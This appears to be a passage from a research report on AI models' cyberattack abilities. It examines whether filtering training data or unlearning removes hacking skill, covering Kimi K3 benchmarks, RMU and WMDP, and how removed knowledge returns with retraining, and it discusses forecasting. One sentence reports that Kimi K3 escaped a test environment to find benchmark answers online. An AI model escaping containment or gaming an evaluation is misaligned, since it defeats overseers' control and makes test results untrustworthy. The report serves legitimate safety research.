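| Browser-engine tasks carried through to code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

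The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain its low scores.

The Decoder suggests that *distillation*, or training one model on another's output, could explain the gap. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain a lot of programming but very little exploitation. Kimi K3 could then have learned general skills from Fable without learning to attack, and the gap would be the result of unintended data filtering.

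This is a conjecture based on an accusation, and the test scores fit several other explanations equally well. Kimi K3 may just be several months behind, as the AI Security Institute had already found with open-weight models. It also trailed in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Blocking requests about attacks would not remove mathematics from the training data, so that gap at least needs another cause.

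Kimi K3 may also have lacked practice. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on security tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, the benchmark of past vulnerabilities, beating Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it came close behind those two. So a Chinese developer could reach roughly the American level through practice, regardless of what the American companies blocked.

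Moonshot's later results also fit the conjecture poorly. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3 and received much more post-training, with the security material removed. Its score on Moonshot's test still rose from 33.3 to 81.0 percent. If Kimi K3 had been limited mainly by a lack of attack material, more training without that material should not have helped so much. General practice at programming and long tasks explains the gain better.

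The zero in the table may also make Kimi K3 look weaker than it was. Code execution is the last stage of an ExploitBench task, and a model gets no credit for it if any earlier stage fails. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall by completing some of those earlier stages. It also achieved code execution on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own test, so its difficulty with the browser engine did not extend to all software. Irregular found it particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques, and a model that had read almost nothing about attacks could hardly have done that.

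### Facts and skills

Filtering reduced knowledge of biology and medicine to around chance on some tests, but Kimi K3.1 Pro could still solve 81 percent of Moonshot's exploit tasks after filtering. The biology and medicine filters started early, which probably explains part of this difference, and the kind of ability involved may explain much of the rest.

A model usually can't work out an obscure fact without a document that states it. Exploiting a flaw requires facts too, but much of the work is reading unfamiliar code, running it, interpreting errors and trying again. Programmers do the same when they fix ordinary bugs, so a company that wants to sell a good coding model can't remove all the material that teaches these skills.

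Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that many attacks come from reasoning about a system rather than from remembered exploit text, and that removing the text therefore leaves the main source of risk in place. Their paper argues for a policy and does not test filtering, but Moonshot's later result is what they would have predicted.

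An invented example shows how much this overlap can matter. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, eight of which are ordinary programming and debugging, and a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time. It completes the exploit 82 percent of the time. If filtering lowers its success on each of the two attack-specific steps to 90 percent, it still completes the exploit 69 percent of the time. But on a one-step quiz question whose answer appeared only in the filtered material, the model would have to guess.

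The results for proteins and programming languages support this distinction. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viral proteins from the training data, the models got worse mostly on those families, and knowledge of the others helped little. But in the programming experiments described earlier, agents used their knowledge of Python to write programs in languages with very little public code. Attack techniques share many steps with each other and with ordinary software work, so they are probably closer to the programming case.

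Filtering may still weaken skills. Answering a health question well takes some reasoning, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models did very badly at it. But their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and could do little reasoning about any subject. In medicine, no one has tested whether a much larger model could work out what a filter had removed. The Moonshot comparison can't settle the question for security because the filter was applied so late.

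An agent can easily look up many of the facts an attack requires, such as how a particular product behaves. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online. Filtering should therefore have the most effect on factual knowledge in a model without access to the web or other documents.

### What defenders lose

Security staff need many of the same abilities as attackers, because they have to find flaws and show that the flaws are real before anyone will fix them. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Removing security data from training makes its model somewhat worse at such checks, as well as at attacks.

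Defenders may lose even more, because they want to find every flaw, while an attacker often needs only one that works. Suppose a system has three flaws and a model's chance of dealing with each equals its score on Moonshot's test.

| Goal | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker exploits at least one of three flaws | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Defender identifies all three | 74% | 53% |

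In this example, the filter barely affects the attacker's chance of success but lowers the defender's by 21 percentage points. The calculation assumes that success on one flaw is independent of success on the others, and that finding a flaw is as hard as exploiting it. Defenders often don't need a working exploit, so their real loss may be smaller. In many systems, an attack also requires more than one flaw, so the filter would hinder attackers more than it does here.

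Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should develop AI that can attack, because defenders can't predict cheap automated attacks on small targets without systems that attack in the same way. To limit the risk, they propose confining these systems to audited cyber ranges and using the results to train agents that can only defend. The argument is most convincing for organisations that can run such a programme securely, and it gives little reason to put the same abilities into a model that anyone can download.

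Small organisations may depend on downloadable (open-weight) models, though. The Decoder reports that the AI company Hugging Face used such models to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to break into it in the summer of 2026. An organisation under attack may not want to send details of its systems to an outside provider, or the provider's safeguards may block its request.

Developers can reduce the downside of leaving material out by giving trusted users more than the public gets. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter a closed model, then connect it to a database of the removed material for approved users only. This relies on the model's ability to use information it never learned, which is also what weakens filtering elsewhere. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. That gives defenders a short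 head start, but once the weights are public, attackers have the same model.

A filter also accomplishes less if only one developer uses it. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, slightly above the filtered K3.1 Pro, although the difference could be a single task. An attacker looking for an open model could have used DeepSeek's, which was about as good, while defenders who preferred Moonshot's would have had to use the weaker, filtered version.

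## Can the knowledge be removed after training?

Filtering requires a decision before training starts. A developer who later finds unwanted knowledge in a model would have to retrain it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead try to make the finished model behave as if it had never been trained on the material. They usually lower a model's scores on questions about the subject, but the knowledge often returns with further training. Some newer methods act during pretraining, and their effects last longer. Researchers have tested these mostly by measuring how well models predict text, and seldom on security.

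### What would count as removal?

A model that stops giving an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define full removal as

I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here θ is the trained model's parameters, *U* is the unlearning method, and *Y* is an unguessable answer to a question. *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The paper's example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the parameters after unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training.

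This is a strict standard for facts, but it doesn't fit skills such as exploiting a flaw, because a skill has no single unguessable answer whose absence would prove it is gone.

### Raising errors and scrambling representations

*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the parameters so that the model gets worse at predicting chosen text. This tends to damage other abilities too, so researchers usually combine it with normal training on text they want the model to keep:

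loss = −(error on text to forget) + α × (error on text to keep)

Training lowers this total, and α sets how much weight the retained material gets. Related methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or to treat every possible next word as equally likely.

Other methods work on a model's *representations*, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it reads. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the best known of these, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

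forget loss = average of ‖*h*(new) − *c* × *u*‖²

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(new) − *h*(old)‖²

Training changes the model's representations, *h*(new), while an untouched copy of the model supplies the originals, *h*(old). On hazardous text, training moves *h*(new) towards *c* × *u*, where *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* is a number that sets how far to push. This target carries no useful information for the later layers. On ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, training keeps *h*(new) close to *h*(old).

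RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". But their early checks were encouraging, because simple classifiers using the model's internal representations answered the test questions only slightly better than chance.

### Measuring success with a quiz

WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published with RMU, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity questions cover four stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it. Some ask about well-known tools, and others require reading code.

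The table shows the percentage of questions that three open models answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 | 28.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 | 30.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

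RMU eliminated about four-fifths of each model's advantage over guessing on cybersecurity questions, with little loss of general knowledge. The other methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B either left more of the cybersecurity knowledge in place or did much more damage to the model's other abilities. But RMU was imprecise and also greatly reduced scores on introductory computer security, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

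Li and colleagues warn that a high WMDP score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps. The AICrypto results described earlier show a large gap in security between having knowledge and combining it in this way. Li and colleagues also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. This inference seems weaker for cybersecurity, since an agent can look up a tool's name or find out by experiment how a program behaves.

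They checked whether the quiz was a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge by testing Zephyr-7B on 122 questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its scores on these were similar to its WMDP scores, both before and after unlearning. But all 122 questions were about biology, so the result doesn't show whether the quiz is a good proxy for more hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

Developers who assess cyber risk now often test knowledge and practical ability separately. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a quiz as well as CTFs and other exploit tasks, but calls even these practical tasks "partial proxies" for attacks on real companies. Unlearning research has been slower to make this change. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still judges a new method by WMDP scores, on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model is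 again Zephyr-7B, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters.

### Hidden or gone?

Further evaluations soon cast doubt on the quiz results. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that small changes to how they asked a question could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10 percent, which is far worse than guessing on a four-option quiz. In such cases the model had probably kept the knowledge but stopped giving usable answers. Further training on unrelated data almost fully restored performance.

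Deeb and Roger designed a more direct test. They divided a set of facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing the facts in some groups would not help a model infer those in the others, and unlearned all five. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. A model that had lost the fifth group's facts could not recover them this way. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy on the fifth group with every unlearning method tested, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent.

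The 88 percent figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60 percent on a four-option quiz, a model guessing at random would still score 25 percent, or about 42 percent of the original accuracy. A model at 88 percent of the original accuracy would score 52.8 percent, which keeps about 79 percent of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there on either measure.

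Unlearning looked more robust when Deeb and Roger removed invented birthdays that they had first taught the model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise reports that, in models that handle both images and text, facts added late in training disappear much faster than knowledge from pretraining. This is probably because added facts are isolated, while pretrained knowledge is connected to the model's other knowledge. Many unlearning tests use invented facts, so they probably overstate how well unlearning removes attack techniques.

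In one of these tests, reported in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models rapidly relearned what gradient ascent and other established methods had removed. A newer method resisted relearning better, though not as well as training the model again without the material. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method, old or new, withstood retraining meant to restore the knowledge.

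Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless training text can bring back forgotten content just by resembling it in form. However, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that with one newer method, forgotten knowledge did not resurface after harmless training in three models with up to 9 billion parameters. This suggests that developers may be able to prevent accidental relearning, though stopping someone who wants the knowledge back is much harder.

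How much this matters depends on who controls the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning again after each round of training, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that this restores some of the effect with little compute. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for models hosted this way. The developer of an open-weight model can't repeat the removal on copies that other people have downloaded.

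Combining methods helps to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues added a method similar to RMU to their filtered models, which made the models less able to use hazardous information that someone supplied. But none of their defences held against every combination of attacks they tried.

### Confining a subject to parameters that can be deleted

Knowledge from pretraining is hard to remove partly because it is spread through the whole model. Some researchers therefore try to control where a model stores a subject while it is learning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a model for biology and trained it on Wikipedia in the following way:

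1. When an article is labelled as biology, training changes only the reserved parameters.
2. When an article is definitely about something else, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. When an article has no label, training can change all the parameters.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

After the deletion, the 254-million-parameter model needed 92 million tokens of retraining on biology to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. A model trained with strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 92 million too. The deletion method kept more of the knowledge in those neighbouring subjects, but training with it was about 5 percent less efficient on general subjects than ordinary training.

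Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues measured how much still ends up elsewhere:

leakage = (tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (target tokens that the labels missed)

Researchers tested how well the method tolerates missing labels by removing Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. The labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, but the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage rate of about 0.7 percent. With filtering, the rate is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. This tolerance could be useful in security, where much of the public record is poorly labelled.

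*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, including cybersecurity. Its method, GRAM, gives each subject its own removable module. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 possible versions of the model, so a company could switch on the cybersecurity module for approved users only.

They express the results as a *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training after which it predicted a subject's text equally well. An ordinary model scores 1. In a test on children's stories, unlearning a finished model lowered the ratio on the removed topics to 0.84, but brief retraining raised it to 0.98. GRAM went from 0.77 to 0.86 and filtering from 0.78 to 0.87. On the more realistic subjects, GRAM and filtering also performed about equally when every document had a label. When half the labels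 were missing, GRAM's ratio was 0.60 and filtering's was 0.85. (A ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of the knowledge remains, because general knowledge of language already makes much of any text predictable.)

Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the effect on removed subjects was larger in bigger models. This is the most relevant localisation experiment for security, but it is far from a test of attack skills. The cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers on operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, and included no collection of writeups or exploits. Ordinary program code stayed in the main part of the model. The main results average over the subjects and measure how well a model predicts papers, not whether it can break into systems. If attack ability comes largely from programming, as the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest,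 deleting a cybersecurity module might leave most of that ability intact.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Gradient ascent works poorly on finished models, but it may be much more durable when it begins earlier. Glarou and Jaggi tested this on medical text in *DETER* (November 2026). They filtered out the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages. Then, after every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. These ascent steps repeatedly pushed the model away from predicting the medical text, whereas filtering alone would only have withheld it.

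They then retrained each model on medical papers from the PubMed database and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as accurately as an unfiltered model did. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
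| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the retraining required by more than 20, while RMU multiplied it by only about 1.5. Suppression's advantage grew with each increase in model size. The comparison across sizes is imperfect because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model to protect its general abilities, and trained only one model for each setting.

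Every model still caught up eventually, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining data. The number of tokens needed also depends heavily on the test. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models were about the same size as the 224-million-parameter model here, but they needed at least 85 million tokens to recover, roughly 700 times as many. One probable reason is that their unfiltered model had been trained on the same kind of Wikipedia article used to test it. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models had been trained on web pages, so they set a lower standard for predicting PubMed papers, and a little training on such papers may have been enough to reach it.

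The results on medical questions are somewhat more reassuring. Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining the largest model well past the point where it caught up on PubMed, and it still did worse on those questions than a model with filtering alone. By then it was no better protected than a model with token filtering.

Suppression can also harm neighbouring subjects. In the largest model, it raised the error on biology questions by 0.59 compared with an unfiltered model, while filtering alone raised it by 0.44. The harm depended heavily on whether normal training and suppression shared the running averages that training software uses to guide each change to the parameters. In the smallest model, the error on biology papers rose by 25.60 with shared averages but only 0.57 with separate ones.

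*DETER* lists cyber misuse among the reasons for the work, but its experiments cover only medical knowledge. They show that suppression can make one body of knowledge harder to relearn in models that are small by current standards, but not that it would weaken a model's ability to find or exploit flaws. Programming is the subject closest to exploitation, so before using suppression on a commercial coding model, a developer would need to know how much it damages the model's programming ability.

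### What documentation density implies

The amount of published material on a subject also affects how easily a model forgets it. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then used gradient ascent to make the models forget where certain people worked. Accuracy on direct questions fell below 20 percent for both the common and the rare biographies. But when the researchers gave a 20-million-parameter model the start of a biography to continue, it still supplied the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the common biographies than for the rare ones.

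The biographies were random, so differences in difficulty can't explain this. Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. Among facts about capitals, authors and other subjects, rare facts were easier to remove than common ones, which appeared at least 100 times as often. In the experiments with invented people, larger models also became better at suppressing an answer while keeping the underlying information.

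None of this work tested attack techniques, so this paragraph is inference. A densely documented technique appears in tutorials, code, bug reports and advice for defenders, and it shares steps with many other techniques. Unlearning it thoroughly would probably mean covering most of that material and making the model somewhat worse at ordinary programming and defensive work. Anyone who wanted to restore the knowledge would have plenty of text for retraining, and an agent with web access could look it up.

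A thinly documented technique may be easier to isolate, and a model would have less public text to relearn it from. But Deeb and Roger recovered facts by retraining on different facts, which suggests that a shortage of text about a technique helps only if the model has lost the knowledge. Thin documentation also doesn't guarantee isolation. If a rare technique combines steps from common ones, a model may be able to work it out again after forgetting every document that describes it.

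Removal would also be harder to verify for thinly documented techniques. Suppose a model scores 30 percent on four-option questions about one of them before unlearning, and 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, afterwards. A study would need about 1,250 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, treating the two sets of answers as independent. For a drop like Zephyr-7B's, from 44.0 to 28.2 percent, about 140 would be enough. Few people could write 1,250 good questions about something that hardly anyone has described, and publishing them would add to the documentation. A practical test would avoid the problem of guessing, but if the model could not carry out the technique before unlearning, its failure afterwards would not show whether unlearning had worked.

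## Can gaps in the public record predict the next capabilities?

Companies and governments that prepare for new attack skills in language models want to know which will appear first. Results so far suggest that counting public documents, though easy, would have missed several of the largest advances. Current forecasting tools mostly don't take documentation into account, and they too have tended to underestimate progress in cybersecurity.

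### Which skills should come first

The three explanations imply that models will acquire attack capabilities in different orders. The most documented techniques would come first under the strong form of the documentation hypothesis, short tasks if inherent difficulty determines the order, and tasks that a program can score if ease of checking does.

| Kind of task | Documentation | Difficulty | Ease of checking |
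|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented, short, easy to check | Early | Early | Early |
| Thinly documented, short, easy to check | Late | Early | Early |
| Well documented, long, easy to check | Early | Late | Early |
| Well documented, short, hard to check | Early | Early | Late |
| Thinly documented, long, hard to check | Late | Late | Late |

A typical CTF challenge belongs in the top row, so a forecaster could predict CTF results correctly for the wrong reason. The three middle rows distinguish between the explanations, but there are few results for them.

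### Extrapolating trends

The simplest forecasts extend a past trend. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this and chose one with two steps:

rating = *c* × release date + *d*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*g* × rating + *h*)))

The rating comes from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The first formula assumes the best models' ratings rise steadily over time. The second converts a rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 100 percent. The researchers checked the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on general benchmarks. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions directly from the release date.

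In February 2025, they used it to forecast scores on Cybench, the set of 40 professional CTF challenges that Zhang and colleagues collected. They expected 55 percent by January 2026 with a simple agent, or 66 percent with the best available software around the model. The best score had already reached 82 percent in November 2025. They also expected a score of 90 percent in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic measured 100 percent on 35 of the challenges for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is 87.5 percent of the full set even if the model would have failed the other five. If it could solve one of them, it reached 90 percent two months before the interval began.

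Human forecasters made the same mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. When they made their forecasts, the best Cybench score was 35 percent. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62 percent, and the result was 82 percent. On the log-odds scale, the score rose almost twice as far as they expected. But their median forecasts for machine-learning research and advanced mathematics were nearly exact.

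Some respondents expected Cybench to be hard and did not extrapolate its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting results that made their models look dangerous. A few individuals did better, including staff of the AI Futures Project, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Forecasters have also underestimated AI outside cybersecurity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, experienced forecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and domain experts gave it 24.6 percent.

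Trends are least reliable when developers change how they train or run models. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capability index rose by 14 points per year after models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for other models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this kind of reasoning.

The AI Security Institute compared its 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks with METR's results, which imply 4.2 months for software tasks in general. If attack writeups were the main driver of progress on cyber tasks, there would be little reason for the two rates to be so close. General programming ability is a simpler explanation, although the two organisations used different tasks and somewhat different models.

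### A common ability score

Researchers often test models on different benchmarks, which makes the scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's index handles this much as an examination board handles papers of unequal difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in α. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on one and 25 percent on the other. At 150, it should score 59 and 72 percent. The same gain in capability adds 20 points to one score and 47 to the other, so a large jump on a single benchmark may not reflect a large gain in capability.

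In June 2026, Epoch AI built a cyber version from about fifteen benchmarks, adjusting for flaws in some of them. For example, it treated 65 percent as the highest possible score on ExploitGym because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the vulnerabilities allowed the required attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

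A single capability score can't show what kind of progress a model has made. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty and the same α. One model scores 50 percent on both, and another scores 90 percent on one and 10 percent on the other. Both models would get the same best-fitting capability score, although they would be useful for very different things.

Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model builds exploits, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in that skill. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding vulnerabilities, because existing models already scored near the maximum on every public test of it. In curl, a heavily audited program that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

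The index is even less informative about poorly documented fields. It left out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, because the AI Security Institute had not published the average number of steps completed. The current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. The index can therefore show a sudden jump within one field, but not whether poorly documented fields improve more slowly over the long term.

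### Fine-tuning as an early warning

Trends are no help when every existing model scores zero, or no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for early signs by giving weak models extra training on a task. They described performance as

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the model's error at predicting text, which falls as models improve. *B* is the score from guessing, and *A* is how fast performance rises once *L* drops below the threshold *E*. Training on examples of the task raises *E*, so the ability appears in a weaker model. The researchers measured how far *E* moved with different numbers of examples, then worked backwards to estimate *E* for only the few examples that fit in a prompt. In some cases, this estimate correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing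 power would have the ability.

The method was tested on four benchmarks of language, knowledge and mathematics, none of them about security. Applying it to attack techniques would be awkward because the most informative training sets often had a few hundred examples, and a thinly documented technique may not have that many. The method would therefore work worst where the public record has gaps. The forecaster would also have to train a model to carry out attacks.

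### Forecasts that relied on training data

Some official forecasts treated data as a limit on attackers. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and that over the next two years only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources would be likely to manage them. That June, CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, said models could not find or exploit flaws on their own because their reasoning and training data were limited.

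The NCSC's timing was good, since no model could complete an expert-level CTF challenge before April 2025. Its reasoning about data has held up less well. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers used a commercial model to run much of the operation. Its developer had already given it the ability, so the attackers did not need an exploit collection to train their own model.

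In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* still listed quality training data among the things an attacker would need to use AI to its full potential. It judged that advanced attacks, fully automated from start to finish, were unlikely by 2027. Models have since completed such attacks on simulated networks that nobody was defending, so the forecast is hard to judge. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a sceptic who doubted that anyone knew how such capabilities "will translate in the field". A forecast about real attacks needs a definition of success that both sides of the debate accept beforehand.

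None of these forecasts used a count of documents for each technique. They show that access to private training data was a poor guide to who could use AI in attacks, which is a weaker finding than showing that the amount of documentation on a technique poorly predicts what models can do.

### How the three predictors compare

The best evidence on ease of checking comes from the security company XBOW, which rated Mythos Preview on several kinds of work. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, XBOW rated the model good or excellent at detecting flaws, only fair at modelling threats, and mediocre at judging whether commands were safe. A tester can confirm a flaw by triggering it, but there is no such simple test for a threat model.

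XBOW also found that taking away access to the running system hurt performance more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A running system lets an agent test its guesses. The result shows that feedback helps during an attack, but not that feedback in training determined which skills the model learned. The judgement tasks may also be harder, or people may write about them less.

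The table compares the three predictors with results described so far. "Cannot tell" means that the necessary measurements are missing.

| Result | Documentation, strong form | Difficulty for people | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models solve standard CTF challenges before narrower kinds | Fits | Cannot tell | No prediction |
| In 2024, models solve only the quickest Cybench challenges | Cannot tell | Fits | No prediction |
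| Models do worse on AICrypto challenges with official solutions | Does not fit | Cannot tell | No prediction |
| Models handle attacks on web browsers unexpectedly well | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Models begin completing long network attacks within months of scoring zero | Does not fit | Fits | Cannot tell |
| Mythos Preview completes Cooling Tower | Does not fit | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
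| Mythos Preview helps find an attack on HAWK that experts had missed | Cannot tell | Does not fit | Fits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps most of its exploit skill without security data | Does not fit | Fits | Cannot tell |
| Mythos Preview is better at detection than at judgement | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fits |

Documentation fits two results and misses four, while difficulty fits three and misses two. Ease of checking makes a clear prediction for only three results. It fits all three, but nobody rated the tasks for ease of checking before seeing the results. These counts are too small and depend too much on judgement to rank the predictors. They also don't test the weak form of the documentation hypothesis, since documentation could help in every case without deciding the outcome.

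Attacks also become easier to check when someone builds a suitable test. A cyber range turns a long attack, which is otherwise hard to score, into an exercise with a clear result. A forecaster would need to know which exercises developers are building, and developers rarely publish this.

In a much larger comparison outside security, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. One scale, atypicality, measures how unusual a question is, so it is a rough stand-in for how little documentation a task has. The study also rated how hard each answer was to guess, then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly.

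Accuracy here is the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, length and guessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, length and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

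Leaving out atypicality and two other features made the predictions only slightly worse, and atypicality was not among the six most useful ratings. Once a forecaster knows what a question demands, knowing how unusual it is seems to add little. However, the ratings for specialist knowledge may already capture some of the effect of documentation, because specialist subjects have fewer documents. Zhou and colleagues also rated the questions and did not count training documents.

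### Why today's density is a weak guide

A count of documents quickly goes out of date, now partly because AI models find new vulnerabilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, dates the first discovery of an unknown vulnerability by an AI model to 2024. Through most of 2025, reports of such discoveries numbered in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500. Among 21 large organisations that Epoch AI tracked, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. Heavy spending on the search for vulnerabilities may explain much of that increase.

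Each disclosure can lead to a patch, an analysis and sample code. These discoveries therefore add to the public record much as AI-written exploits do, mostly in areas where models already do well.

Developers also make training material that never becomes public. Suppose one technique has 10,000 public documents and another has 10, and each tenfold increase in documents adds 10 percentage points to a model's success rate. The model's success rates on the two techniques would then differ by 30 points. If a developer generates 1,000 private examples of each technique, and each example has the same effect as one public document, the difference shrinks to about 10 points even though the number of public documents stays the same.

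Practice through reinforcement learning can also make up for missing text, though the earlier experiments suggest that it does little for models that almost never succeed at first. It also requires someone who knows the system well enough to build a realistic exercise. Models may therefore continue to struggle in fields with almost no documentation, but whether a field has a hundred documents or ten thousand is much less useful for forecasting.

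### A study that would decide the question

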